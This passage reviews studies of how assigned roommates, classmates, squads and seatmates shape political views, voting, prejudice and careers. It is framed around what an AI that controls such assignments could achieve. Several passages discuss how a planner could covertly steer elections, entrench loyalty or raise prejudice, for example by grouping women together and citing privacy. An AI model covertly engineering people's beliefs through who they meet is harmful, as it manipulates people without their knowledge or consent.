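On this estimate, each new friendship reduced the gap between two students by nearly a full point in about six months. This large effect depends on the assumption that groupmates who didn't become friends had no influence on each other. Students may also have picked up opinions from people they saw around campus but didn't name in the survey. In one case the researchers considered, the group week created nearly twice as many of these unnamed ties as named ones, and both kinds influenced opinions equally. Friendship would then account for only about a third of the reduction, or 0.32 points.

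The true figure may be well below a full point, because "friendship" in the survey covers weak ties. Students described about a quarter of the extra ties that the groups created as acquaintances, and many pairs spent less than half an hour a week together. Most of the new friends mainly shared leisure activities, and hardly any mainly shared political ones. Half an hour a week with an acquaintance is unlikely to move two people a whole point closer. More likely, either close friends had very large effects or some of the influence came through other people.

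The survey also relied on students' memory of where they had stood before university. A smaller follow-up in June 2015 tested this kind of memory by asking students to recall the position they had given in March 2014. About 90% came within one point of their earlier answer, but those who were wrong tended to remember their old position as closer to their current one than it had been. Algan and colleagues think this error would make the estimated effect too small, because it hides some of the real change.

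### Half a point or a whole one?

The March 2025 version of the Sciences Po study gives two sizes for the effect of friendship, 40% of an SD of the opinion gap in the abstract and 65% in the introduction. Only the 65% matches the results in that version, where the effect is 0.96 points and the SD is 1.47. The 40% matches an earlier draft, in which Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect at a little more than half a point, so the abstract seems not to have been updated.

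In the final version, published in the *American Economic Review*, Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2026) put the effect at 44% of the average opinion gap. This figure and the 50% in the 2025 introduction both appear to describe the same effect of 0.96 points, which is 50% of the average gap in March 2014 (1.93) and 44% of the average gap before university (2.19).

The difference between the drafts is more serious. All versions concern the same university and the same group week, yet the estimated effect of sharing a group rose from 0.09 points in 2023 to 0.16 in 2025, and the estimated effect of friendship rose with it. Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2019) put the effect of friendship at only a quarter of the average gap. The supplement to the published version also reports several alternative calculations, with results between 0.67 and 1.24 points. Reasonable analytical choices can therefore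 change the estimate by a factor of about two. The estimate for placement is smaller but safer, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about who influenced whom.

### Friends who already agreed

The groups mainly stopped students' views from drifting apart. In about 4% of all pairs, both students moved away from each other's position during the six months. Sharing a group lowered this share by about 2 percentage points but had no detectable effect on how often both students moved toward each other.

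Algan and colleagues also divided the pairs by how far apart they had been before university. The table shows the changes in this gap that they attribute to sharing a group and to friendship.

| Distance before university | Effect of sharing a group | Effect of friendship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 point | −0.17 | −0.90 |
| 2 points or more | −0.08 | −0.55 |

The effects on students who had started close together are statistically clear, while those on students who had started further apart could be chance. The researchers explain this by what friends do together. Two students who both care about left-wing politics will talk about it and join the same societies, while two political opponents may become friends over a shared love of literature and avoid politics. Membership records from the survey support this. Friendship raised the chance of joining the same political association by about 25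 percentage points among pairs who had started close together. Among the other pairs, the increase was about 5 points, which could be chance.

But friendship between opponents may still have an effect. The study's estimate for opponents, 0.55 points, is more than half as large as its estimate for allies, and it is less precise. The two estimates differ by about 0.35 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 0.5, so the two groups might have responded equally. Friendship probably has a larger effect between people who already agree, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is between people who don't.

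Two allies who start at the same position can't get any closer, so their gap can only grow. In the sample, pairs of students who started within a point of each other drifted about half a point further apart on average, and friendship prevented this. A planner could use such friendships to keep supporters loyal, but they are little help in winning new ones.

People also showed homophily within the compulsory assignment, becoming friends less often with political opponents. In the same group, 20.5% of pairs with identical politics became friends, compared with 12.5% of pairs three points apart and fewer than 5% of pairs more than four points apart.

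Single cases can look different from the average. Algan and colleagues mention Jacques Chirac, who arrived at Sciences Po in 1951 as a communist sympathizer and met Bernadette Chodron de Courcel, a classmate from an aristocratic family. They married in 1956, and Chirac later led the French right and became president. Her family may have changed his politics, or he might have moved right without her, as many young radicals do. Random assignment can measure the average effect of such meetings, but it can't show why one person's views changed.

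The effects at Sciences Po are probably larger than a matching system could produce elsewhere, for two reasons. In a recent survey, 54% of its students were very interested in politics, compared with 11% of young people in France. The students also met as they were starting university, when they had few other friends competing for their attention. But the university imposed only a week of contact, and a system that controlled rooms and classes could impose far more.

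### Roommates at the polls

A planner doesn't need to change anyone's opinion to affect an election, because it is enough to change who votes. At Florida State University, researchers tested whether roommates who met by chance in 2016 voted alike. They used public records of who had voted, so students couldn't exaggerate. Their test works in four steps:

1. Count the pairs of roommates who did the same thing, meaning that both voted or both stayed at home. In the 2016 presidential election this was 63% of pairs.
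2. Shuffle the same students into imaginary pairs and count again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times. The average is the agreement to expect by chance. It already includes the effect of a campaign that reached the whole campus, because such a campaign would make imaginary roommates alike too.
4. See how often a shuffle produces at least as much agreement as the real rooms. This share is the p-value, and a low one means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

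The researchers ran two versions of the shuffle. In the free shuffle, any student could receive any other student as an imaginary roommate. The strict shuffle swapped only students of the same gender, hall and suite type, which removes influences such as a polling station next door to one hall.

| Election | Real roommates who did the same thing | Excess over the free shuffle | Excess over the strict shuffle |
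|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 63% | 7 points (p = 0.04) | 3 points (p = 0.12) |
| 2018 | 60% | 8 points (p = 0.02) | 5 points (p = 0.04) |
| 2020 | 61% | Not clearly above chance | Not clearly above chance |

Across the three elections, real roommates matched on whether they voted 1.83 times on average, compared with 1.65 under the free shuffle and 1.74 under the strict shuffle. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The 2018 result is the most interesting because the students had moved in together two years earlier. The effect faded in 2020, possibly because turnout at the university was so high that most pairs would have matched anyway, which left little room to detect influence.

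The strict shuffle probably understates the effect. For 41 students, the sample contained no other possible roommate of the same gender, hall and suite type. They stayed with their real roommates in all 10,000 shuffles, so any influence between them counted as chance.

The sample is small, however. Of more than 6,000 first-year students in university housing, only 423 had a randomly assigned roommate and agreed, along with that roommate, to take part. They formed 225 pairs, so an excess of five percentage points is about 11 pairs. Roommates who both volunteer for a study may also get along better than most and so influence each other more.

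The researchers compared how well roommates' and parents' voting predicted whether students voted. In 2016, 73% of students voted if their roommate did, and 61% if their roommate didn't. Among students whose parents had voted in all four national elections from 2008 to 2014, 73% voted, compared with 64% of students whose parents had voted in none. A roommate of three months therefore predicted voting about as well as parents did. In 2018 the differences were 11 points for roommates and 10 for parents, and in 2020 both had almost disappeared.

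This comparison probably overstates roommates' influence because, unlike the shuffles, it doesn't subtract the similarity that comes from living in the same hall. The difference between children of voters and children of nonvoters also reflects money, education and neighborhood, so it doesn't measure parental influence alone. And parents had already influenced the students before they arrived, so roommates could only affect what was still open to change.

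The effect also seemed to differ between men and women at first. In 2016, women agreed with their roommates 8 points more often than the strict shuffle predicted, while men agreed with theirs slightly less often than chance. By 2018, both agreed with their roommates about 5 points more often than predicted. Because there were so few pairs, the early difference is weak evidence that women are easier to influence, although some other research also suggests they are.

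The study doesn't show who influenced whom. A student might walk to the polls with a roommate who was going anyway, or feel embarrassed to be the only one who didn't vote. A student might also stay home because the roommate wasn't interested. Both kinds of influence would make roommates more alike, but only the first would raise turnout. Someone who wanted to help one party would need to know which is more common before pairing its supporters with regular voters.

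Other research suggests that closeness matters. In a field experiment, Sinclair, McConnell and Green (2012) found that people affected whether others in their household voted, but found no such effect on neighbors. Bergan and colleagues (2022) found that some messages encouraging students to vote also affected the recipients' roommates, but only roommates who had already registered. Casey Klofstad found that University of Wisconsin students who often discussed politics with their roommates were more active in civic groups, and that the difference lasted for years. But they weren't more likely to vote, and many had chosen their roommates, so those who talked about politics may have been more active to begin with.

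### Politicians who sit side by side

Most members of the European Parliament sit with their party group in alphabetical order, so they don't choose their neighbors. *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica, 2019) found that two members of the same group were about 7% less likely to vote differently if they sat side by side. Seating differs between the Parliament's Brussels and Strasbourg chambers, and members who had been neighbors still disagreed less often when they sat apart.

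Algan and colleagues compared this with their own result by calculating a persuasion rate, the share of disagreeing pairs who come to agree because somebody put them together. They counted two students as agreeing if they were no more than one point apart. About 60% of pairs who hadn't shared a group disagreed, and sharing a group lowered disagreement by 3.4 percentage points, which gives a persuasion rate of about 5.7% (3.4 divided by 60). For the European Parliament, the rate was between 5.4% and 7%, depending on the method. Teenagers who played games together and professional politicians therefore responded to a very similar degree. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since agreeing on a yes-or-no vote isn't the same as being within one point of somebody on a scale.

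Alphabetical seating may put compatriots together because surnames are related to nationality. Iceland's parliament avoids this by drawing seats by lot. The lottery also mixes the parties, which most parliaments seat separately. Lowe and Jo (2021), in *Legislature Integration and Bipartisanship*, found that two members of different parties were about one percentage point more likely to vote alike when the lottery had seated them together. The effect was gone by the following year. Members with more neighbors from other parties were no more likely to break with their own party's leader.

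The results from Iceland are the stronger evidence on opponents, because seats there were assigned truly at random and the neighbors belonged to rival parties. They suggest that sitting next to an opponent leads to small, temporary concessions. Perhaps a member who hasn't followed a minor bill checks how the neighbor is voting. Neither parliament is a perfect guide to ordinary people, though. As Algan and colleagues point out, politicians may vote alike for strategic reasons, for instance by trading one vote for another, and ordinary voters have no such votes to trade.

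### Years in the same company

A roommate or seat neighbor is one person among many, and the contact usually ends within a year. The classic study of longer exposure took place at Bennington, a small women's college in rural Vermont. In the 1930s, Theodore Newcomb found that students grew steadily more liberal during college, although over two thirds of their parents were Republicans. Newcomb believed that most of them had deliberately chosen between their family's values and those of their teachers and fellow students. When Newcomb and colleagues contacted them again 25 and 50 years later, most were still liberal.

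These women moved much further than students in any of the roommate studies, but nobody had assigned them to Bennington. Their families chose the college, and some daughters may have been ready to leave their parents' politics behind. They also lived through the Depression and the New Deal, which changed the politics of many people who never went to college. The study can't separate the influence of fellow students from that of teachers. *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation* reports that some later studies found college made students more liberal, while others found little or no effect after allowing for what students were like beforehand.

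Many of the women settled in liberal communities after graduating, which seems to have helped them keep their new views. Those who returned to the places where they grew up were more likely to go back to their old politics. As in the Midwestern drinking study, later company may have kept the influence going, so a matching system might lose much of its effect on people who go home afterward.

Changes in school boundaries come closer to random assignment. In 2002 the schools of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, in North Carolina, stopped busing pupils for racial balance and drew new boundaries. Children who lived near each other but on opposite sides of a new line were assigned to schools with very different pupils. Billings, Chyn and Haggag (2021), in *The Long-Run Effects of School Racial Diversity on Political Identity*, compared these neighbors as adults. White students were about 2 percentage points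 less likely to register as Republicans when the share of minority pupils in their assigned school was 10 percentage points higher.

Families who lived a few streets apart had little control over where the line fell, although the assignment wasn't a lottery. The result is notable because it appeared years after the children had left school, and because it concerns party registration, which people don't change lightly. The schools may also have differed in their teachers, funding or discipline, so classmates may not explain all of it. The direction of the effect is also harder to plan for. White pupils may have changed how they thought about race, and that may have changed which party appealed to them. They didn't simply copy their classmates' opinions, since many of the children were too young to have a party.

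People who move to another state replace nearly all the people they see every day at once. Cantoni and Pons (2022), in *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?*, compared each voter's behavior before and after a move, using Americans who moved between 2008 and 2018. They concluded that location explains about 37% of the difference in turnout between states, and a slightly smaller share of the difference in party affiliation. If turnout is ten points higher in one state than in another, someone who moves from the lower-turnout state to the higher one becomes about 3.7 points more likely to vote.

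Movers choose their destination, and some may pick a state because their politics are already changing. Comparing each person before and after the move removes fixed differences between people, but not changes already under way. A new state also brings different election laws, local media and campaigns. In some states, only registered members of a party can vote in its primary, which gives newcomers a practical reason to join one. The 37% therefore includes much that an AI couldn't change by introducing people to each other.

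## Does assigned contact change attitudes toward other groups?

White pupils in Charlotte may have become less likely to register as Republicans because going to school with minority pupils changed how they thought about race. This explanation relies on the contact hypothesis, the idea that people become less prejudiced toward a group when they get to know some of its members. If the hypothesis is right, an AI that assigns rooms and teams could change how whole groups see each other, even if the people it brings together never talk about it.

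### Allport's conditions

The psychologist Gordon Allport set out the best-known version of the hypothesis in 1954. Allport did not expect every meeting to help. Contact should reduce prejudice when four conditions hold:

- The two sides meet as equals.
- They share a goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- An authority they respect, such as a school or a church, supports the contact.

A manager and a cleaner from different ethnic groups may pass each other every day for years without meeting any of the first three.

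Surveys that link contact to tolerance have the same selection problem as studies of friends, so the best evidence again comes from institutions that assign people at random. These institutions usually provide conditions that favor tolerance too. Roommates have equal status and the university's backing, and army recruits in the same squad also have to cooperate all day. An AI that introduced strangers in a less favorable setting might increase tolerance less, or reduce it.

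### A roommate of another race

Kremer and Levy, who studied drinking among roommates, also worked with Boisjoly, Duncan and others on *Empathy or Antipathy?*, a study of race. The researchers followed white students who entered a state university between 1997 and 2000 and were assigned roommates by lottery. Most students answered a first survey before meeting their roommates, and the researchers surveyed them again two to six years after they entered.

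White students who had lived with a Black roommate were a third to a half of a standard deviation more favorable to affirmative action, which gives some preference to minority applicants. They also agreed more strongly that a diverse student body is essential to a good education. They reported about three more contacts a month with people of other races, on top of an average of 20. But they had no more friends of other races than other white students, and were no more committed to goals such as promoting racial understanding.

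For white students, living with a Black person seems to have mattered more than living with a supporter of affirmative action. Black students arrived with much more favorable views of the policy than white students, so the white students might have picked up their roommates' opinions, but the effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for what each roommate had thought on arrival. If the roommate's race did matter more, an AI that searched only for roommates with the right opinions would miss some of the most effective matches.

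The main weakness is that only 35 of the 1,278 white students had a Black roommate. Eight of those 35 had wanted to abolish affirmative action when they arrived, and five of the eight later changed their minds, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Boisjoly and colleagues call it suggestive rather than definitive. There were also signs that the effect faded. Among the oldest students, most of whom had graduated by the second survey, those with Black roommates and those with white roommates gave almost the same answers about abolishing the policy.

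A larger share of students had mixed rooms at the University of Cape Town, where Corno, La Ferrara and Burns (2019) studied 495 new students. J-PAL's *Reducing Racial Stereotypes by Encouraging Interaction in South Africa* reports that the university's random allocation gave 154 of them a roommate of another race. The researchers measured prejudice with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people link words and faces and is meant to detect stereotypes they might not admit to. After a year, white students in mixed rooms showed 0.6 SD less prejudice against Black people than white students with white roommates. Among all students in mixed rooms, an index of friendships with other races was 0.57 SD higher, and stated attitudes were 0.25 SD more positive.

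These effects are larger than almost any effect in the studies of grades or ideology. But psychologists disagree about how well implicit tests predict behavior, and only about 114 of the students were white. The follow-up was also at the end of the first year, so it didn't measure whether the change lasted after the roommates separated.

The Cape Town study also measured how roommates affected Black students' grades. Black students' grades rose by 0.26 SD when they shared a room with someone who wasn't Black, which closed about a third of the gap between Black and white students. The gain was larger when a white roommate was less prejudiced, and one without prejudice added 0.12 SD more than an average white roommate. This creates a conflict for anyone who designs the matches, because the white students with the most prejudice to lose are also the ones whose Black roommates are likely to benefit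 least.

### Which members of the group people meet

Surveys can't show whether people would act on their new attitudes when doing so requires a sacrifice. The US Air Force Academy provides a better test because it randomly assigns students to groups called squadrons. At the end of the year, it moves everyone to a new squadron, where they have to choose a roommate. In *The Impact of College Diversity on Behavior Toward Minorities*, Carrell, Hoekstra and West used the dormitory key log to find out whom 2,602 white men chose. They left out men whose new squadron included a Black student from their old one, so any Black roommate was somebody new.

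About 6.7% of the white men ended up with a Black roommate. The share was 8.4% among men whose Black squadron mates in the first year had above-average high school records, and 5.0% among the others. An increase of one standard deviation in those records raised the chance of choosing a Black roommate by about 1.5 percentage points, a relative rise of nearly a quarter but only one or two more mixed rooms for every hundred white men.

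The number of Black squadron mates mattered less. Across all the white men, having one more made no clear difference to the chance of choosing a Black roommate later. Among those from states with few Black residents, each additional Black squadron mate raised that chance by about two percentage points, but this result is less certain. Meeting a Black student whose high school record was in the top third also raised the chance, while meeting one from the bottom third had no detectable effect.

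It's unclear what white students were responding to. Black students' predicted college grades had no clear effect, so Carrell and colleagues suspect that a good high school record reflects other traits, such as persistence. People seem to judge a group partly by the few members they meet. An AI that controlled assignments could choose those members, introducing white students either to the Black classmates most likely to impress them or to those most likely to struggle. White men who had seen a Black squadron mate drop out were about three percentage points less likely to choose a Black roommate, although this could be chance, or something else about the squadron could explain both the dropout and the choice.

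### Eight weeks in a Norwegian squad

In 2014 three battalions of the Norwegian army agreed to randomly assign women to some squads and not others. In *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) followed 781 men through eight weeks of boot camp. A squad usually had six members, who trained together, slept in the same room and couldn't leave the base. Of the 153 rooms, 57 included at least one woman.

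By the end of boot camp, men in mixed squads were 14 percentage points more likely to think that mixed teams do at least as well as single-sex ones, and 8 points more likely to say that men and women should share housework equally. Training together closed over 40% of the initial gap between men's and women's views on each question. After boot camp, men from mixed squads went into military jobs with a slightly higher share of women, about 12% instead of 10%.

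The first of these results reflects a change in the all-male squads more than in the mixed ones. Before boot camp, 63% of the men thought well of mixed teams. Over the eight weeks, this support fell by 11 points in all-male squads and hardly changed in mixed squads. Sharing a group had a similar effect at Sciences Po, where it mainly stopped students from drifting apart. At boot camp, though, the drift seems to come partly from grouping men only with other men. An institution that housed men this way would be changing their opinions too, even if its staff saw the arrangement as neutral.

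Six months later, the difference between the two groups had disappeared. Everyone had moved to a new squad after boot camp, and squad members no longer shared a room or spent their evenings together on the base. Support for mixed teams fell by another 11 points among men from all-male squads, and support among men from mixed squads fell to the same level. In the following years, the two groups chose fields of study, occupations and workplaces with similar shares of women. About half of the men had not answered the questions by the six-month mark, so that comparison is less precise than the first. It could have missed a modest lasting effect, but not one as large as the original.

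Dahl and colleagues think the change might have lasted if the men had kept living with women. Men who left a mixed squad went back to a mostly male army, where nothing supported the attitudes they had formed. A single assignment by a matching system may therefore not be enough to produce a lasting change. The drinking study did find an effect that outlasted the shared room, possibly because a roommate who drank led to new friends who drank.

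### Teammates and opponents

Contact can also be competitive. Lowe (2021) randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket leagues or to a control group that didn't play. Some players joined single-caste teams and others joined mixed teams. The castes of their opponents also varied at random, so Lowe could measure the effect of playing with men from other castes separately from the effect of playing against them.

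According to VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, having teammates from other castes led to more friendships across caste lines and more efficient trade between castes, while having opponents from other castes reduced both. The men all played in the same sports league, and the contact differed mainly in whether they won together or at each other's expense. In Allport's terms, the opponents had equal status and official support but no shared goal.

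Lowe told the American Economic Association that schools could apply this by replacing individual work with small group projects in which pupils "succeed and fail together". Schools could just as easily do the reverse. Suppose a program puts pupils from two ethnic groups in the same class, gives the top five a prize, and sorts project teams by ethnic group. Pupils from the two groups would see each other every day, but mostly as rivals. The class would still look well integrated in a record of who shared a classroom.

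### From teammates to strangers

Lowering hostility between groups requires people to think better of members they haven't met. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa tested whether contact has this effect among Christians who had fled the Islamic State, many of whom believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped the attackers. Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur teams for two-month leagues and added three Muslims, who had also fled, to a randomly chosen half of the teams and three more Christians to the other half.

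The leagues met Allport's conditions about as well as a real program can. Teammates had to cooperate, the Muslim players were as skilled as the added Christians and got about the same playing time, and local Christian leaders endorsed the project. Muslims made up only about a quarter of each mixed team, so that the Christians would feel comfortable.

Behavior toward other players changed a great deal. Compared with Christians on all-Christian teams, those with Muslim teammates were:

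- 13 percentage points more likely to say they wouldn't mind joining a mixed team the next season
- 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize
- 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months after the league ended.

Mousa found no such change outside the league. Every player received a voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and an invitation to a mixed evening of dinner and dancing. Christians who had Muslim teammates were not detectably more likely to use either than those who had none. They were also no more comfortable with having Muslim neighbors, and they blamed Muslim civilians no less for Christian suffering. Players from mixed teams did agree more strongly, by 0.43 SD, with statements about national unity, especially that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

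In the Air Force study, by contrast, white men acted differently toward Black students they had never met. But those students were cadets in the same academy, just as the Muslim players who got votes for the prize belonged to the same league. The effects of contact may carry over more easily to strangers in a familiar role than to strangers elsewhere. Fear could also explain the difference, since driving to Mosul so soon after the war took more courage than sharing a room with a fellow cadet.

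Christians on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers. Mousa found this in an exploratory analysis, and only a few teams reached a final, so it needs another test. If it holds up, an AI that assigned players and could predict which teams would win would have some control over whether players became more tolerant of strangers.

A planner also has to choose between many short contacts and a few long ones. In another Indian field experiment, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) compared the two. VoxDev reports that meeting many members of another group corrected false beliefs about the group, while spending longer with one member built social and economic ties. Neither effect extended fully to the rest of the group.

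### Talking to the other party

Affective polarization, or dislike of the other party's supporters, is different from disagreement about policy. A Democrat can come to like Republicans without moving to the right. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired American strangers from opposite parties for video calls and chose the topic at random.

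When the cross-party pairs described their perfect day to each other, their feelings toward the other party became much warmer, but the effect had largely worn off three months later. When they discussed their disagreements, such as why each supported their own party, their feelings didn't change. Neither kind of conversation did much to strengthen their commitment to democratic norms, for instance by making them less willing to support a politician who broke those norms. A matching system that also suggested a topic would therefore have more influence than one that only introduced people.

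CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which talking with a supporter of the other party reduced hostility for at least three months. Participants had worried that the conversation would be uncomfortable, but they enjoyed it as much as talking with someone from their own side. People who would refuse a suggestion to meet an opponent may therefore misjudge how it would feel.

### The average effect

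Paluck, Green and Green (2019) searched for experiments that had assigned contact at random and measured its effect at least a day later, and found only 27. On average, contact in these experiments reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations. Sharing a group at Sciences Po had a smaller effect, narrowing political gaps by 0.11 standard deviations.

The average covers very different prejudices, including those against elderly and disabled people. Contact had substantially weaker effects on racial and ethnic prejudice, and none of the experiments tested whether it reduced such prejudice in adults over 25. Few of them varied Allport's conditions, so the review couldn't establish which ones are necessary. Later experiments by Lowe, Mousa, and Dahl and colleagues filled some of these gaps, and their results suggest that the effect in practice would be smaller than 0.39 SD. In Norway the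 effect was gone after six months, and in Iraq it mostly didn't extend to people outside the league.

### How far an AI could spread contact, or prevent it

A small minority has only so many members to meet. In the lottery that Boisjoly and colleagues studied, there were 47 Black students and 1,647 white ones. If every Black student had roomed with a different white student, and each of those white students had moved by half an SD, the average for all white students would have moved by

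(47 / 1,647) × 0.5 SD ≈ 0.014 SD

This is close to nothing, no matter how good the matches are. Reaching more people would require larger groups, such as squadrons and classes, or moving the same few people from group to group.

Room assignments in the Norwegian army show how much the arrangement matters when the minority is larger. The army usually put at least two women in a room, so its 119 women were in 57 of the 153 rooms. With one woman per room, they would have been in 119. Dahl and colleagues found no sign that the number of women in a room changed the effect on men, but the comparison is weak because only 11 rooms had a single woman. The army had a reason to group women, since spreading them out to reach the most men would have left each one as the only woman in her room.

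A planner who wanted to lower men's support for mixed teams could instead put the women in rooms together. The women would fill 20 rooms of six and leave the other 133 rooms to men, whose support would probably fall as it did in the all-male squads. The planner could defend this on privacy grounds.

Researchers have tested much less whether assigned contact can increase prejudice, since few would set out to cause it. Besides Lowe's cricket opponents, Mousa cites studies in which people became more prejudiced after seeing members of another group without speaking to them. Contact with a privileged group can also reduce sympathy for a poorer one. Boisjoly and colleagues found that white students with roommates from wealthy families became less supportive of redistributing income.

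## Do the people we are placed with change our careers?

The Norwegian recruits lost their new attitudes after they went back to a mostly male army. A career could prevent this kind of fading, because it determines whom a person works with for years, how much they earn, and often where they live. A student who goes into banking because of a classmate will work with bankers, and may come to share their views on tax.

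From 1986 to 2006, Copenhagen Business School put new business economics students into groups of about 35. Staff knew only the students' gender, age and citizenship, so the groups were otherwise as good as random. Fischer, Gorshkov and colleagues (2025), in *Peers, Heirs, and Careers*, linked the groups to Danish employment records. Two students from the same group were 37% more likely to end up in the same workplace than two students from the same year but different groups. Just after graduation they were twice as likely, and ten years later still about 20% more likely. They were less than 3% more likely to share an industry or an occupation, so the groups seem to have affected whom people worked with much more than what kind of work they did.

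Rich students gained the most from their groups. Sharing a group made two students 94% more likely to work together if each had a father among the top 1% of earners in Denmark, compared with 24% for students without such fathers. For students with top-earning fathers, each additional groupmate who also had one raised wages by about 1.4%. Other students had no detectable gain from rich groupmates. A planner who mixed rich and poor students to spread opportunity might therefore achieve little, and putting the rich students together could add to their advantage.

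### Former founders and new start-ups

People don't always copy their companions' careers. Harvard Business School divides each year's students into sections of 80 to 95, who take all their first-year classes together in one room. A computer program balances the sections by gender, ethnicity, previous industry and other traits, but not by whether students have already founded a company. As a result, some sections had no former founders, while in others they made up at least a tenth of the students.

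In *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, Lerner and Malmendier (2013) studied the classes of 1997 to 2004. Sections with more former founders produced fewer new ones, the opposite of what we would expect if students imitated their classmates. When the share of former founders was one standard deviation higher (two or three more students in a section), the share of the other students who started a company around graduation fell from 3.9% to 2.9%.

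The drop came entirely from companies that didn't succeed. Lerner and Malmendier counted a company as successful if it went public, sold for more than $5 million, or reached 50 employees or $5 million in annual revenue. Former founders had no detectable effect on the number of successes. Only 26 entrepreneurs in the sample met this standard, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone undetected. Still, the difference between the effects on successes and on failures is statistically clear.

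Lerner and Malmendier think that former founders talk their classmates out of weak ideas. They checked two other explanations. One was that founders led classmates to take more entrepreneurship courses and so to judge their plans better, but enrollment in those courses didn't change. The other was that founders put classmates off business in general with stories of how hard it was. In that case enrollment should probably have fallen, and founders whose companies had failed should have been the most discouraging. But founders who had succeeded seemed to deter weak start-ups about as much, although the numbers were small.

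Start-up rates also varied 44% less among sections with many former founders than among sections with few. This fits the idea that when a section has several founders, at least one will probably spot the flaw in a plan. Some of the difference may be arithmetic, since rates closer to zero have less room to vary, and nobody recorded what the students said to each other. But an AI that assumed people become like the people around them, and so tried to encourage start-ups by supplying founders as classmates, would have got fewer start-ups.

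### Pay and takeovers decades later

Some graduates of the same school did become more alike. In *Executive Networks and Firm Policies*, Shue (2012) followed 596 graduates who were chief executives or chief financial officers between 1992 and 2009 at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Most had left Harvard decades earlier. Executives from the same section were about 7% more alike in salary and bonus, and 11% more alike in whether they tried to buy other companies, than executives from different sections of the same year.

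To turn this likeness into a peer effect, Shue used the linear-in-means model, the standard model in which a person's outcome depends on the plain average of the peers' traits. In a simplified form,

executive's pay = ρ × own traits + τ × section's average traits

The strength of the peer effect is γ = τ / ρ. If γ is 0.2, a change in the section's average traits moves an executive's pay one fifth as much as the same change in the executive's own traits. Averaging the equation over a whole section gives

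section's average pay = ρ × (1 + γ) × section's average traits

Peer influence therefore multiplies the gaps between sections by 1 + γ but doesn't change the gaps within a section. Variance is based on squared gaps, so the ratio of between-section to within-section variance grows by a factor of (1 + γ)². For salary and bonus, Shue found that this ratio was about 50% higher than chance would produce. The square root of 1.5 is about 1.22, so γ is about 0.22.

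This calculation can't show whether the executives still influenced each other. They might have learned the same habits from one professor, or helped each other into similar companies early on. Executives from the same section were about 25% more likely to work in the same industry, though the share was still low, at 6.5% compared with 5.2%. Shue used class reunions, which are held every five years, to separate old influences from current ones. In the year after a reunion, changes in pay were 25% more alike within sections than between them, and acquisition decisions were 13% more alike. Both effects were more than twice as large as in other years, which a professor's lessons from decades earlier couldn't explain.

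Executives also seemed to benefit from their friends' luck. When a good year for an industry raised an executive's pay, the pay of section-mates in unrelated industries tended to rise too, even after Shue controlled for the performance of their own companies and industries. Perhaps they bargained harder because they compared themselves with their friends, or perhaps their friends' companies had become better alternatives to their own employers. Shue describes a clique of eleven from the class of 1949, seven of them from one section. Two of them teased Tom Murphy, the head of a broadcasting company, by suggesting that another member was four times as rich, and one of them recalled that Murphy "looked like he had had a cardiac arrest".

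The evidence is less clear for other decisions. Shue found no clear similarity in dividends or cash holdings, and only weak signs of similarity in total pay, which includes shares and options. Still, the reunion result suggests that an AI could revive an old influence with a few days of contact if it knew who had once been close.

### Choosing what to study

A student's major comes before any of these decisions and limits many of them. Dartmouth roommates had no detectable effect on each other's majors, but *Be as Careful of the Company You Keep as of the Books* (De Giorgi, Pellizzari and Redaelli, 2009) found a large effect among classmates at Bocconi University in Milan. Students there took the same courses for three semesters and then chose between business and economics, and only 13% chose economics. For each course, the university randomly assigned students to lecture classes of about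 200, so some students were repeatedly placed together by chance.

De Giorgi and colleagues treated two students as close peers if they were placed in the same class for at least four of seven courses. A student had about 18 close peers. Having one more close peer who chose economics raised the student's own chance of choosing it by 7.4 percentage points.

Two classmates might both choose economics because the same lecturer inspired them, rather than because one influenced the other. To separate these explanations, the researchers used the overlap between groups. Suppose that Pat shares classes with Lee, and Lee shares other classes with Sam, but Pat and Sam share none. If Sam arrives with a strong interest in economics, Sam may win over Lee, who may then win over Pat. A lecturer who inspired Pat can't explain the link between Sam's interest and Pat's choice, because Sam never attended Pat's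 lectures. The researchers used the traits of students in Sam's position to predict what students in Lee's position would choose, and then measured how students in Pat's position responded to those predicted choices. A simpler comparison without this step found no clear effect.

The estimate of 7.4 points is probably too high. If one convert raises the chances of 18 other students by 7.4 points each, the expected number of further converts is

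18 × 0.074 ≈ 1.3

With an effect that large, each student drawn to a major would draw in more than one other, and whole groups would end up in the same major, so a smaller effect is more plausible. In the study, the effect appeared mainly among students who had not been set on economics when they arrived, which suggests that such students are more open to influence.

Following their peers into a major may have lowered some students' earnings. De Giorgi and colleagues found that students who chose the major most popular among their peers, despite having relatively better grades in the other subject, graduated with lower marks than students who followed their grades against their peers. They also earned less in their first jobs and reported more problems at work. But the lottery didn't determine which students followed their peers, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and the university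 had job information for fewer than half of its graduates.

*Peer Effects and Academic Major* (Albert and Wozny, 2021) studied how third-year students at the US Air Force Academy influenced first-year students in the same squadron. The number of older students who had chosen a field did not affect whether first-year students chose it. But first-year students were more likely to choose a field that was popular among the squadron's best students, and less likely to choose one popular among its weakest. Both effects were very small. If the share of the best students who had chosen a field rose by ten percentage points, a first-year student's chance of choosing it rose by about 0.3 points.

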